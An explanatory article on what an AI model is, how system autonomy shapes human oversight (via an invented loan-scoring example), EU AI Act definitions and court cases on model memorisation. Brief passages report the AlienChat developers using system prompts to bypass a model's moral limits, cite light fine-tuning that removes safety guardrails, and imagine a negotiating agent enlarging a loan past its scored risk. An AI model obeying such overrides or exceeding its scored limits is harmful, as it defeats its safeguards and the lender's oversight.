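# What an AI model is, and how its autonomy and its outputs determine the oversight it needs

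## How data becomes a score, a decision and an action

An AI model is a component that turns inputs into outputs, using logic that a computer learned from data or that people wrote. Banks use models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, and hospitals use them to flag possible bleeding on head scans. A model affects people only through an AI system, which is one or more models together with the data feeds, screens, rules and tools that make them usable. The same model can be part of a system that leaves every choice to a person or one that leaves a person almost nothing to do. How people should supervise the system, and how late they can still correct it, depends on how much it leaves to them as well as on the model.

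An invented loan application introduces most of the vocabulary. A lender trains a model on its past loans. A 34-year-old woman who earns €40,000 a year asks to borrow €10,000, and the model estimates an 8% probability that she will default (fail to repay). The lender also applies two checks that are separate from the model. It refuses every applicant under 18, using a rule that a programmer wrote, and everyone who scores above a threshold of about 9%. She passes both checks, so the lender pays out the loan.

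*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system in which a trained model produces a probability of default and the lender's own thresholds sort applicants into low, moderate and high risk. Low risk leads to approval, moderate risk to a review and high risk to rejection. Coded business rules then work out the interest rate.

### From past loans to a payment

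The lender begins with training data. Each past loan is a row that records what the lender knew about the borrower and how the loan ended. That outcome is the label, which the model learns to predict. The lender had to decide how to define it, such as whether a borrower who pays sixty days late has defaulted, and the model's predictions will follow that definition. At this stage a person can also check the data for wrong entries, for kinds of borrower who rarely appear, and for people who are missing altogether, since the lender has no repayment record for anyone it turned away.

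Training then fits the model to the rows. Suppose the lender picks logistic regression, a simple and common kind of model. As Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains, it works in two steps: it adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights, together with a constant called the bias, are the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. For every past loan the training procedure compares the model's probability $p$ with what happened ($y = 1$ for a default, $y = 0$ for repayment) and computes a penalty:

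$$\text{loss} = -\,y \ln p \;-\; (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A borrower given an 8% chance of default adds 0.08 to the total if they repaid and 2.53 if they defaulted. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whichever direction lowers the total. People don't set the weights by hand, but they choose the inputs, the kind of model and the size of each adjustment, and they can change any of these and train the model again.

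The invented lender ends up with four parameters. Write $x_1$ for the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years, $x_2$ for her years in her present job and $x_3$ for the loan as a fraction of her yearly income:

$$z = -3.0 + 0.55\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + 2.0\,x_3, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Anyone can read a model this small and question it. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) similarly reduces a loan-default model to a scorecard. High total interest received and low total payment add 5 points each, a long time since the last payment and a small last payment add 2 each, and a high income, a recent loan and a low outstanding principal add 1 each. The card flags a default at 11 points out of 17. A loan officer with no knowledge of statistics could ask why a high income counts towards default. The officer could also see that the card, as written, can rate only running loans, because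 six of its seven items don't exist until a loan has started. People can't read a neural network with millions of weights this way, and Google notes that some models need sophisticated visualisation before people can interpret them at all.

Before using the model, the lender should test it on loans kept out of training. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the EU AI Act's definitions, calls these loans testing data, used to confirm a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. Someone at the lender can review the results and refuse to release the model.

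The woman's application form and credit file show one missed payment, five years in the job and a loan worth a quarter of her income. Running the trained model on this input is called inference, a word EU law also uses for deriving the model itself. The sum is −3.0 + 0.55 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −2.45, which converts to a probability of 7.9%, rounded to 8%. The parameters do not change.

Here, a person can check whether the input is true. If the credit bureau has recorded the applicant's one missed payment twice, $x_1$ is 2, the score is 13%, and she is refused. The model has worked exactly as it did in testing, so further testing on clean data would not reveal the mistake. The applicant is best placed to notice it, provided somebody shows her the inputs.

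An 8% score means that roughly eight in a hundred applicants with that score should default. To turn the score into a decision, the lender compares it with a threshold, which Google defines as "a value that a human chooses", as opposed to one that training produces. The lender sets its threshold at about 9% by comparing what it earns on a good loan with what it loses on a bad one. In an example from Google's glossary, a patient's score stays at 0.95 from one year to the next while the threshold rises from 0.94 to 0.97, so the system diagnoses the disease in the first year but not in the second. Similarly, if a manager lowers the loan threshold to 7%, the applicant loses the loan even though her score hasn't changed. The age rule is even easier to inspect because it is a line of code. A programmer can rewrite it in a minute without retraining anything, and it excludes a 17-year-old regardless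 of score.

The decision then stays in a database until payment software picks up the approval and sends €10,000. Before then, a person can hold the transfer, check the account number or notice that three borrowers share one account. Once the money has gone, the lender has to recover it from the borrower under the loan contract.

Most of the points where a person could intervene are outside the model. *CredWise* (2026), a framework for assessing credit risk, treats the prediction model as one part of a larger workflow. That workflow may also have to show how reliable a probability is, why the model produced it and what other evidence is relevant to the case.

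### Four ways of using the same model

Suppose the lender installs this model, with the same four parameters, in four different systems. The last is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and using tools.

| Use | What the system does | If no person acts | What a person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Shows "8%" to a loan officer | No answer goes out | Any wrong answer |
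| (b) | Shows "approve" and waits for the officer to confirm | No answer goes out | A wrong answer that the officer notices before confirming |
| (c) | Applies the threshold and sends out the answer | The answer goes out and, after an approval, so does the money | A wrong payment, if someone steps in before the transfer |
| (d) | Negotiates amount, rate and term with the applicant, then pays | The whole deal goes through | Mainly what somebody ruled out in advance |

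The sharpest break is between (b) and (c). In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe it by distinguishing a "gate", a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any result, from a "switch", a person who can redirect a process that otherwise runs without them. Their test is whether an output would still take effect without the person. Without the loan officer, (a) and (b) would stall, while (c) and (d) would continue. An officer whose signature is compulsory counts as a gate even when they sign by routine.

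That last point means a gate can guarantee little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, addresses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes in effect automated. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it ran by itself. So although (b) formally belongs with (a), it may work like (c) when operators are busy.

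The officer in (b) also has less information than the officer in (a), who sees the 8% score and has to judge how much weight to give it. In (b), the screen shows only a recommendation based on a threshold someone else set, so an applicant at 8.9% looks the same as one at 1%. The lender can easily fix this by displaying the score beside the recommendation.

Use (d) is difficult for a different reason, because it contains no single decision to look at. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as producing streams of small actions that may each matter little but can add up to serious harm. If a person reviews every action, the lender gains little from using an agent. In the loan case, the agent might lower the interest rate, lengthen the term and then offer the applicant €20,000 instead of the €10,000 she asked for. Every message reads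 like ordinary salesmanship. But the 8% applied to a loan of €10,000. For €20,000 the same model gives 12%, well above the threshold, and nobody will see that number unless someone has told the agent to run the model again.

All four systems use the same model, but they differ in what a person can still prevent. So for any use of an AI model, we have to ask what kind of oversight it needs and whether that oversight works in practice.

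### Who oversees, and when

Under the European Commission's text, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except as a private hobby. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a lender that builds and runs its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. If the lender buys the system from a software company, the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The company may then know the training data and the weights, while the lender knows its applicants.

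Human oversight means the arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter working definition, in which oversight is a deliberate activity where one or more people monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. It is effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. By that standard, an officer who opens every file without reducing harm has not overseen effectively. The overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the overseer be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider either builds in the necessary measures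 or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. In the case of the duplicated missed payment, the officer needs to see the credit file as well as the 13%, and needs permission to act on what the file shows.

People can exercise oversight at three moments.

Before use, they can test the model, set the threshold, write the age rule and decide what the system may access or change. For an agent, this includes the tools and permissions it holds, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls its action space. These should be just large enough for the task. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write an agenda of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human. The agenda could include a rule such as "No change to the amount without a new score". Baum and Laux count such limits as oversight only if somebody can revise them in light of how the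 system behaves; otherwise, they consider the limits part of the design.

After each output, a person can examine the application before the answer takes effect. The EDPS considers that review at this point can matter most, because harm to the individual is still avoidable. For Baum and Laux, the person must be able to act before the output takes effect, however long the delay, so a lender that holds the day's approvals until an evening review still has this opportunity.

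Afterwards, people can read the logs, hear complaints and look for patterns. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests recording every override and auditing a fixed share of decisions (10%, for example), including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Some faults show up only at this stage. One duplicated missed payment looks like bad luck, and reviewers need hundreds of files to see that the credit bureau's data feed is broken. Gaube and colleagues call work on this scale systemic oversight, and its remedies are retraining or redesigning the system or changing how people work with it. Baum and Laux therefore treat later review as a way to correct future decisions. That description doesn't fit appeals well, because an appeal can still get this applicant her loan, although by then she may have lost whatever she wanted the money for.

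In uses (a) and (b), the lender can oversee the system at all three moments. In (c), it can check each output only if it builds in a pause and assigns staff to do the checking. In (d), oversight relies mostly on limits set beforehand and logs reviewed afterwards, and a person joins the negotiation only when one of the hand-over conditions is met.

If a system needs frequent human correction to function or to avoid harm, the EDPS checklist treats that as a design defect and advises against putting the system into production until the risk is addressed. A lender whose officers overturn a third of recommendations should check the model, the inputs and the threshold before hiring more officers.

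## What an AI model is and where the AI system begins

A lender that wants to know why its officers keep overturning recommendations has to know which part of the system it is checking. In the loan example, the parts are easy to tell apart. The model is a formula with four parameters, and the threshold, the age rule and the credit bureau's data feed lie outside it. The parts of a commercial chatbot are harder to separate, and different companies may own them. Regulators and courts still have to separate them, because EU law gives one set of duties to model providers and another to those who provide or deploy systems.

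Existing definitions give little help. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and its near-synonyms but only 43 of "AI model", with some double-counting in both figures. Writers often describe a model only as part of a system.

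### A representation or a component

Definitions of "model" fall roughly into two groups. Some writers mean a representation of something else, such as the outside world or the patterns in a dataset. Others mean the finished artefact that building or training produces, with its particular weights and structure.

The loan model is a model in both senses, since its four parameters summarise how the lender's past borrowers behaved and a training run produced them. Older AI research tended to use the first meaning. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook describes agents that use a "model of the world" to work out what they can't observe, and Sun and colleagues give the example of food going off in a closed fridge. Such a model predicts what will happen, and another part of the agent decides what to do.

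Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, fit this description poorly. Developers first train them to predict text, and Sun and colleagues accept that GPT-3 was, at that stage, a model of the text it had learned from. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means training it further to make it more useful and less offensive. Fine-tuning also makes the network resemble its training text less, yet no developer concludes that it has become less of a model. Sun and colleagues infer that people in the industry now use the word for a component, the part that does the reasoning, and that the name survives mainly because the technique came out of research on "language modelling". They suggest that a fine-tuned GPT-3 might still count as an imprecise model of the perfect AI assistant, but that seems strained, since nobody has a perfect assistant to compare it with.

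Official definitions moved in the same direction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose AI definitions many lawmakers have borrowed, changed its wording twice in five years. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published their own definitions in between.

| Source | Wording | Meaning of "model" |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "actionable representation of all or part of the external environment" | Representation |
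| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data" | Representation |
| OECD, 2022 | "actionable representations of all or part of the external context or environment" | Representation in the text, component in the diagram |
| OECD, 2024 | "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences from inputs" | Component |

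In 2019 the OECD distinguished the model from the "operational logic", the mapping from all of a system's inputs to all of its outputs. For the lender, the operational logic would be the whole process from application form to approval, and the model would be the representation of borrowers used in that process. In 2022 the OECD merged the two to simplify its framework. The new diagram replaced "operational logic" with "AI model", but the written definition still described the model as a representation. According to the text, models also "interact" with their environment, which Sun and colleagues reject. They point out that a game-playing model produces a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move.

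In 2024 the OECD widened the term "model" to include any function from inputs to outputs. It did so because some systems learn by trial and error which action to take, without representing the world, and so had no model under the old definition. The memorandum that made this change kept the earlier meanings, and Sun and colleagues find five different descriptions of a model in it. OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that presents the memorandum, acknowledges that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and adds that the OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition of an AI system.

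The EU then used closely related wording in the AI Act, which does allocate duties. The Act imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, however the provider puts them on the market. The lender's model estimates only one thing, so it falls outside this category, while the language model under a chatbot falls inside it. But as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* notes in its abstract, the Act never defines "AI model" itself. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, comes closest. It describes a model as an essential component of a system that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The loan formula alone is therefore not a system, but the recital leaves open whether a company that adds a filter or a set of instructions has changed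 the model.

### What training leaves behind

People sometimes describe a model as data combined with logic. In the loan model, the logic is the formula the lender chose. The word "data" is less clear, because it could mean the records of past loans, the new applicant's details or the parameters. Parameters are data in the sense that any file of numbers is, and in 2019 the OECD called a model "a data object". The description is misleading if it suggests that the model still contains the loan records.

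To see what happens to a record, suppose that the applicant from the example had been one of the past borrowers and had repaid. Training compares the model's probability with the outcome and moves each parameter a little:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,(p-y)\,x_j$$

Here $w_j$ is a weight, $x_j$ her value for the matching input and $\eta$ the size of the step. Her $p$ is 0.079 and her $y$ is 0. With a step size of 0.01, her one missed payment moves the first weight from 0.55 to 0.5492, and her five years in the job move the second from −0.1 to −0.104. The next borrower's row moves them again. Training comes to rest where all these pushes cancel out:

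$$\sum_i p_i\,x_{ij} = \sum_i y_i\,x_{ij} \quad \text{for each parameter } j$$

For the constant, where $x$ is always 1, this means that the predicted probabilities of default add up to the number of defaults that occurred. For missed payments, it means that the total across all borrowers, with each borrower's count weighted by their predicted risk, equals the total among those who defaulted. So fitting the model to a file of 20,000 loans produces four numbers that satisfy four equations, and nobody can work out one woman's missed payment from those numbers.

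Some models do keep the records they were built from. A nearest-neighbour model, an old and simple kind, scores an applicant by finding, say, the 50 past borrowers most like her and counting how many of them defaulted. It has no weights to fit. The stored records are the model, so anyone who receives a copy also receives the lender's customer files.

A large language model lies somewhere between these two, and where it lies depends on the text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training raises the probability it gives to whichever token came next in the text. A sentence that appears once makes one small adjustment to the parameters among billions. The words of a famous song may appear on hundreds of websites, and every copy adjusts the parameters in the same direction. With enough parameters and enough copies, the network can learn to give each next word of the song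 a probability close to 1.

Suppose a lyric is 200 tokens long and the system draws each token at random according to its probability. If the correct token has a probability of 0.3 at every step, the chance of producing the whole lyric is less than one in $10^{100}$. At 0.99 the chance is 13%, and at 0.999 it is 82%. If the correct token is always the most probable one, a system that always picks the most probable token would print the full lyric every time. The network can therefore reproduce the lyric in response to a short question even though it contains no text file of it.

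### Whether a model contains the works it learned from

Two courts ruled on this within a week of each other, and at first sight they disagree.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had brought against OpenAI. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* distinguishes memorisation, where a work stays in the model's parameters, from regurgitation, where it appears in an answer. The court found both unlawful and based its finding on memorisation on the models' outputs. The lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) translates the judgment, and users needed no trick prompts to obtain them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the tokens of the memorised passages had probabilities "often close to 100%". The judges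 left open how memorisation works in detail. According to HLC's case summary, they also thought it irrelevant that the models hold the works as probability values instead of plain copies.

OpenAI had relied on a copyright exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works in order to analyse them. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court accepted the exception for assembling the training data but not for training the model. The court reasoned that a copy that remains in the finished model no longer serves text and data mining.

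Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling mistakes an incidental by-product of training for copying and stretches the idea of reproduction well beyond its purpose. This objection is more persuasive for the temporary copies that any training run makes than for a lyric that the finished model outputs on request, because the songwriter loses the same royalty whether or not anyone meant the model to keep the words.

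The London judgment came first, on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its photographs, 12 million of them according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Getty had to drop its claim about copying during training. As Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* recounts, Stability's witnesses testified that all training had taken place on cloud servers outside the UK, where British copyright law doesn't apply. Getty also dropped its claim about the generator's output after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts.

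Getty's remaining claim was that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" of its works, which British law forbids people to import. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an intangible thing such as a set of weights can be an "article" that someone imports, and that exposure to Getty's pictures had altered these weights. But she also found that the weights held learned patterns and features and never the visual information of the photographs, as Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* summarises. She rejected the claim because "an infringing copy must be a copy", a sentence quoted by Sookman (2025) in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*.

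The Munich court found copies in a model and the London court found none, but the findings mostly do not conflict because the claimants tried to prove different things. GEMA showed the court lyrics that the models had produced. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK, and that this was enough. As Sookman notes, it did not argue that the weights contained its pictures. The London court therefore decided what follows legally when the weights hold no copy. It had no reason to search them for one, so its finding is poor evidence about image generators in general.

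Evidence from the London trial, however, suggests that an image generator may retain parts of its training pictures. Some of the generated pictures carried Getty's watermark, and Getty won a narrow trademark claim as a result. If repetition determines what a model retains, as it seems to with song lyrics, an image generator is likely to retain a watermark that appears on so many of Getty's photographs.

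The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, had already addressed a similar question about personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, published in December 2024, the Board advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer has to show that, given all the means someone might reasonably use, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or would obtain it by querying the model.

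This is the most useful of the three approaches because it replaces an argument about the word "contain" with a test. The four-parameter loan model would almost certainly pass, and the nearest-neighbour model would fail at once. A language model might pass for most of the people in its training data and fail for a few whose details appear many times. Testers would need to disconnect any web search first, or they could mistake a page the system had just looked up for something the model had memorised.

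Neither ruling is final. OpenAI announced that it would appeal, and Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the Munich Higher Regional Court could review the judgment and that questions could be referred to the EU's Court of Justice. In London, a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge did so because the meaning of "infringing copy" has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" and for software more generally. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in 2026.

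If Getty wins, whether someone in the UK can lawfully use the model may depend on how they reach it. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when somebody downloads them. Stability also offers a web version that runs on servers abroad, so using it imports nothing. British users could then lawfully use the model online, even though bringing it into the country would be unlawful.

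In the Munich case, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It recognised that training data is hard to remove from a finished model. Bird & Bird suggest output filters, licences and retraining as possible ways to comply. A filter can keep the lyrics from reaching a user, but they stay in the model's parameters, and the court counted their presence there as an infringement too. To end that second infringement, OpenAI would need a licence, a retrained model or servers in another country.

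### Drawing the line between model and system

A filter does not fix memorisation because it is separate software that works on the model's output. Sun and colleagues use the OECD's 2024 text to derive three tests for whether a component is part of the model. A component belongs to the model if the system needs it to make inferences, if training changes its parameters, and if those parameters usually stay fixed once the system is in use. They then shorten this to define a model as "trained parameters and their architecture".

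They define the architecture as the exact specification of the calculations that turn an input into an output. In the loan model, it is the formula with the four numbers left blank. Without it the parameters are useless, because nobody could tell what to multiply by what. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface with the outside world, any further components, and the configuration that connects them.

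Suppose the lender builds its negotiating agent on a language model that it rents from another company, and then makes four additions.

| Addition | What it does for the lender | Part of the model? | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before every conversation, such as "no change to the amount without a new score" | No, it is text | Rewrite it |
| Retrieval database | Holds the current loan terms, which software looks up and adds to the prompt | No, the system reads it while running | Replace the wrong document |
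| Fine-tuning adapter | Adds a small set of weights trained on the lender's past negotiations | Yes | Detach it or train it again |
| Output filter | Blocks messages that promise approval | No, if it is a list of forbidden phrases | Edit the list |

The adapter is the surprising entry, because it arrives later than the rest of the model and from a different company. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the original weights stay frozen and the adapter adds a correction to them:

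$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is one of the network's large tables of weights, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Training sets the weights in $B$ and $A$ just as it set those in $W$, and the two thin tables can't produce an answer by themselves. Sun and colleagues therefore count $B$ and $A$ as part of the model that these tables correct.

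Output filters are harder to classify. Many companies use a small neural network trained to recognise forbidden content, so the filter has trained parameters too. Sun and colleagues say that such a filter is part of the model in some cases, but later in the same paper they treat output filters in general as components of the system. Under their own rule, several trained parts count as one model when they work together on a single inference and none can do the job alone. A trained filter can judge a message no matter who or what wrote it, so it is best understood as a second model inside the same system.

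Company labels don't reliably show where the model ends and the system begins. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering, which is outside the model under Sun and colleagues' definition. They think a company that sells a model with filters attached is still selling a model and should have the same legal obligations as any other model provider.

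### Who has to fix what

AlienChat was a Chinese app that offered virtual companions. According to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026), it gained 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, in less than a year. Then users complained about sexual content and the police opened an investigation. Police experts examined 12,495 chat excerpts from 150 paying users and classed 3,618, or 29%, as obscene. The obscene excerpts came from 141 of the 150 users.

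The people behind the app had connected it to a language model from abroad, which they had not trained, and written system prompts to get past the model's moral limits, according to the first judgment as reported in the newspaper 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months for producing obscene materials for profit.

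The defendants argued that any large language model can write sexual text and that their app merely gave people access to that ability. Their lawyer also maintained, according to etnet's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026), that the prompts were meant to make the companions livelier and more human. The court focused on what the defendants had added to the model. It found that they had designed and tuned the app to keep producing obscene content, that the output was highly controllable and predictable, and that they had real control over it. The output was predictable only in a limited sense, because 71% of the excerpts were not obscene. Nobody could have said which messages would be obscene, but the developers could expect nearly every paying customer to receive some.

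The defendants appealed, and SUD.UA's *У Китаї вперше розглядається кримінальна справа щодо ШІ-сервісу за непристойний контент* reports that the appeal court adjourned to hear technical experts on how far the developers had shaped the content. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene materials for profit and upheld both sentences. The lower court had doubted that private chats between one user and a machine amounted to dissemination in the usual sense.

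Sun and colleagues, who wrote before the appeal ruling, think their definition supports the first court's conclusion, since the defendants changed the system but not the model. An expert could use the same distinction to check the claim by running the same model on the same conversations with and without the prompts and counting the obscene replies. If there are far fewer without the prompts, the people who wrote them could have prevented most of the problem by removing them. That result wouldn't fully clear the model's supplier, which was not on trial in Shanghai. A model whose limits can be overridden by a well-written prompt has a weakness that only the supplier can train away.

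Italy's action against ChatGPT in 2023 shows the opposite mismatch, in which a regulator restricted the system over a problem that was partly in the model. The data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT there, finding, among other things, that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting and processing the personal data used to train the underlying algorithms. The service returned after OpenAI added notices and ways for users to exercise their rights. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI never publicly clarified whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from earlier training.

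Notices and objection forms belong to the system, and adding them doesn't change the model's parameters. In this case one company controlled both the system and the model, so it could at least have retrained the model. If an Italian bank had received the same order for a chatbot it ran on a rented model, it could have added the notices or shut the chatbot down. It couldn't have changed how the model was trained, so an order about training data has to reach whoever trains the model.

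Records are much easier to manage when they are stored in a database. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped photographs of faces from the web, turned them into numerical faceprints and sold a search service that matched new pictures against them. By 2024 its collection held more than 50 billion images. A settlement in the United States restricted who could use the faceprint database but let Clearview sell the recognition algorithm without it. In effect, the parties treated the database and the model as two products. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia instead concluded that the faceprints were biometric data about identifiable people. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the database belongs to the system, and its owner can lock it or delete one person's entry. The settlement did not address anything the algorithm had retained from the faces used to train it.

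The definition's creators say it still leaves some cases open. They are unsure whether an AI agent's tools and the contents of a retrieval database are part of the system or part of its surroundings. For the lender, it matters more in practice who can change them. The lender can correct loan terms in its own files, but if the terms come from a public website, it can only stop the agent from reading that site.

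### When a modified model gets a new provider

Responsibility can also move when one company alters another's model. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a numerical test based on training compute, the amount of calculation that training takes. Sun and colleagues report that a modification using one third of the original model's training compute may result in a new model, and that whoever puts that model on the market can become its provider.

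If the original model took $3 \times 10^{24}$ calculations to train, the threshold is $10^{24}$. The lender's four additions all fall far below it. Writing a prompt, filling a database and listing forbidden phrases use no training compute, and training a small adapter on a few thousand negotiations uses a tiny fraction of that amount. The lender therefore remains answerable for its system but doesn't become the provider of the language model. The AlienChat developers, who worked through prompts, would also have stayed below the threshold, however much they changed what users saw.

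A compute test is practical because a company can work out before it starts whether it will cross the threshold, and an inspector can check the figure afterwards. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model changes. Sun and colleagues cite Volkov (2024), in which light fine-tuning with very little compute was enough to get around a model's safety guardrails, and they note that much heavier training may alter its behaviour less. The threshold is also relative, so the more compute the first developer used, the more a second company can use to change the model before it counts as a provider.

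The two definitions treat an adapter that removes a model's refusals differently. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, the adapter is part of the model, so adding it changes the model. Under the Commission's test, the change is far too small to make the person who added it a new provider. That person therefore has none of the duties of a model provider, even though the original developer did not make the altered version.

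Other researchers have proposed tests that are closer to the actual worry. Pacchiardi and colleagues would treat a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough, measured directly or through a proxy. Hacker and Holweg would sort modifications by type, counting system prompts, retrieval and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and jailbreaking as substantial. Sun and colleagues object that neither scheme first defines the model being modified. They admit that their own definition can show that the adapter changed the model and the prompt didn't, but not how big a change is enough. Measuring behaviour seems the best match for a rule about safety, though it costs more than counting calculations and regulators would have to agree on what to measure.

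### Models that nobody trained

Every part of Sun and colleagues' definition depends on training, and they say they wrote it for neural networks. The loan formula still fits the wording because a training procedure set its four parameters, but a model that people wrote by hand does not.

*How Simple Can It Get?* derives the points on its scorecard from loan data. An experienced loan officer who has never seen the data could write down the same items, points and cut-off from memory of past customers. The two cards would treat every borrower identically, but only the first card's points could count as trained parameters, because the officer's were not derived from data.

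The OECD's approach avoids this difficulty because it allows for models that people develop "manually or automatically". OECD's *What is AI?* describes symbolic systems, in which human engineers supply the knowledge and the software reasons with it. One example is the chess computer Deep Blue. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, and it found good moves largely by searching through possible sequences of moves. A definition based on trained parameters would exclude the part of Deep Blue that did the reasoning.

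Sun and colleagues partly answer this objection by offering a broader, conceptual definition alongside the narrow one. Under the broader definition, a model is whatever makes inferences from inputs and forms the reasoning or knowledge core of a system. They intend their conceptual framework to cover hand-written AI as well. For practical use, they would keep the narrow definition, because they see the greatest need for regulation in neural networks. If a law should also cover systems without an identifiable model, they would prefer that lawmakers add a separate provision rather than broaden the meaning of "model".

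That may be sensible for rules about general-purpose models, all of which are currently neural networks, but it works less well for lending. A refused applicant suffers the same harm from either scorecard, and the lender needs to be able to correct both. However, a reviewer should look for the mistake in a different place for each card. With the trained card, they would examine the loan records and how the lender defined a default. The hand-written card has no records to examine, so they would have to ask the officer why a high income earns a point towards default.

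## Learned logic, coded logic and what the law counts as AI

Reviewers use different methods to check logic that people wrote and logic that a computer fitted to data. Lawmakers use much the same distinction to decide which software counts as AI, so it also affects which systems anyone has a legal duty to check.

### Checking a rule and checking a score

The lender's age rule has a specification, a statement of what the software should do, which is to refuse anyone under 18. A reviewer can compare the code with it. If the programmer wrote "refuse if age is 18 or less", the reviewer will see that the code also refuses 18-year-olds. The reviewer can then try unusual cases, such as an applicant born on 29 February, one with no date of birth on file, or one who is 17 when she applies and 18 when the lender answers. The last case exposes a gap in the specification, because nobody decided which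 day counts. Once the lender decides, there is a right answer for every applicant.

The default score has no complete specification. The reviewer can check that the software multiplies and adds correctly, but nobody can write down the correct score for the woman who wants €10,000, which is why the lender needs a model. The weight of 0.55 for each missed payment is right only to the extent that borrowers who miss payments default that much more often, and only loan records can show whether they do.

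A single case can't settle whether the score is good either. If the age rule refuses a 30-year-old, the code is wrong. But if the woman with the 8% score defaults, the score may still have been good, since an 8% score doesn't rule out a default. The reviewer therefore has to test the score on many borrowers, and the results hold only for borrowers and conditions like those in the test. A recession could make the score inaccurate even if nobody changed the software, while the age rule would still refuse the same people.

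An expert system, which applies specialists' knowledge written as rules, is a middle case. Suppose a hospital interviews its doctors and writes 300 rules. One rule concludes "possible meningitis" from a fever and a stiff neck. Another recommends a lumbar puncture for possible meningitis unless a scan suggests raised pressure in the brain. A program called an inference engine finds the rules that match a patient and feeds each conclusion into further rules.

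A doctor can read any one of these rules and object to it, but the combined effect of the rules is much harder to work out. With only 20 yes-or-no symptoms, there are $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible combinations, and some will trigger sets of rules that no doctor considered together. A rule may also be medically wrong even if the programmer copied it perfectly. So the hospital needs to have doctors review the rules and to test the system on past patients whose diagnosis is known.

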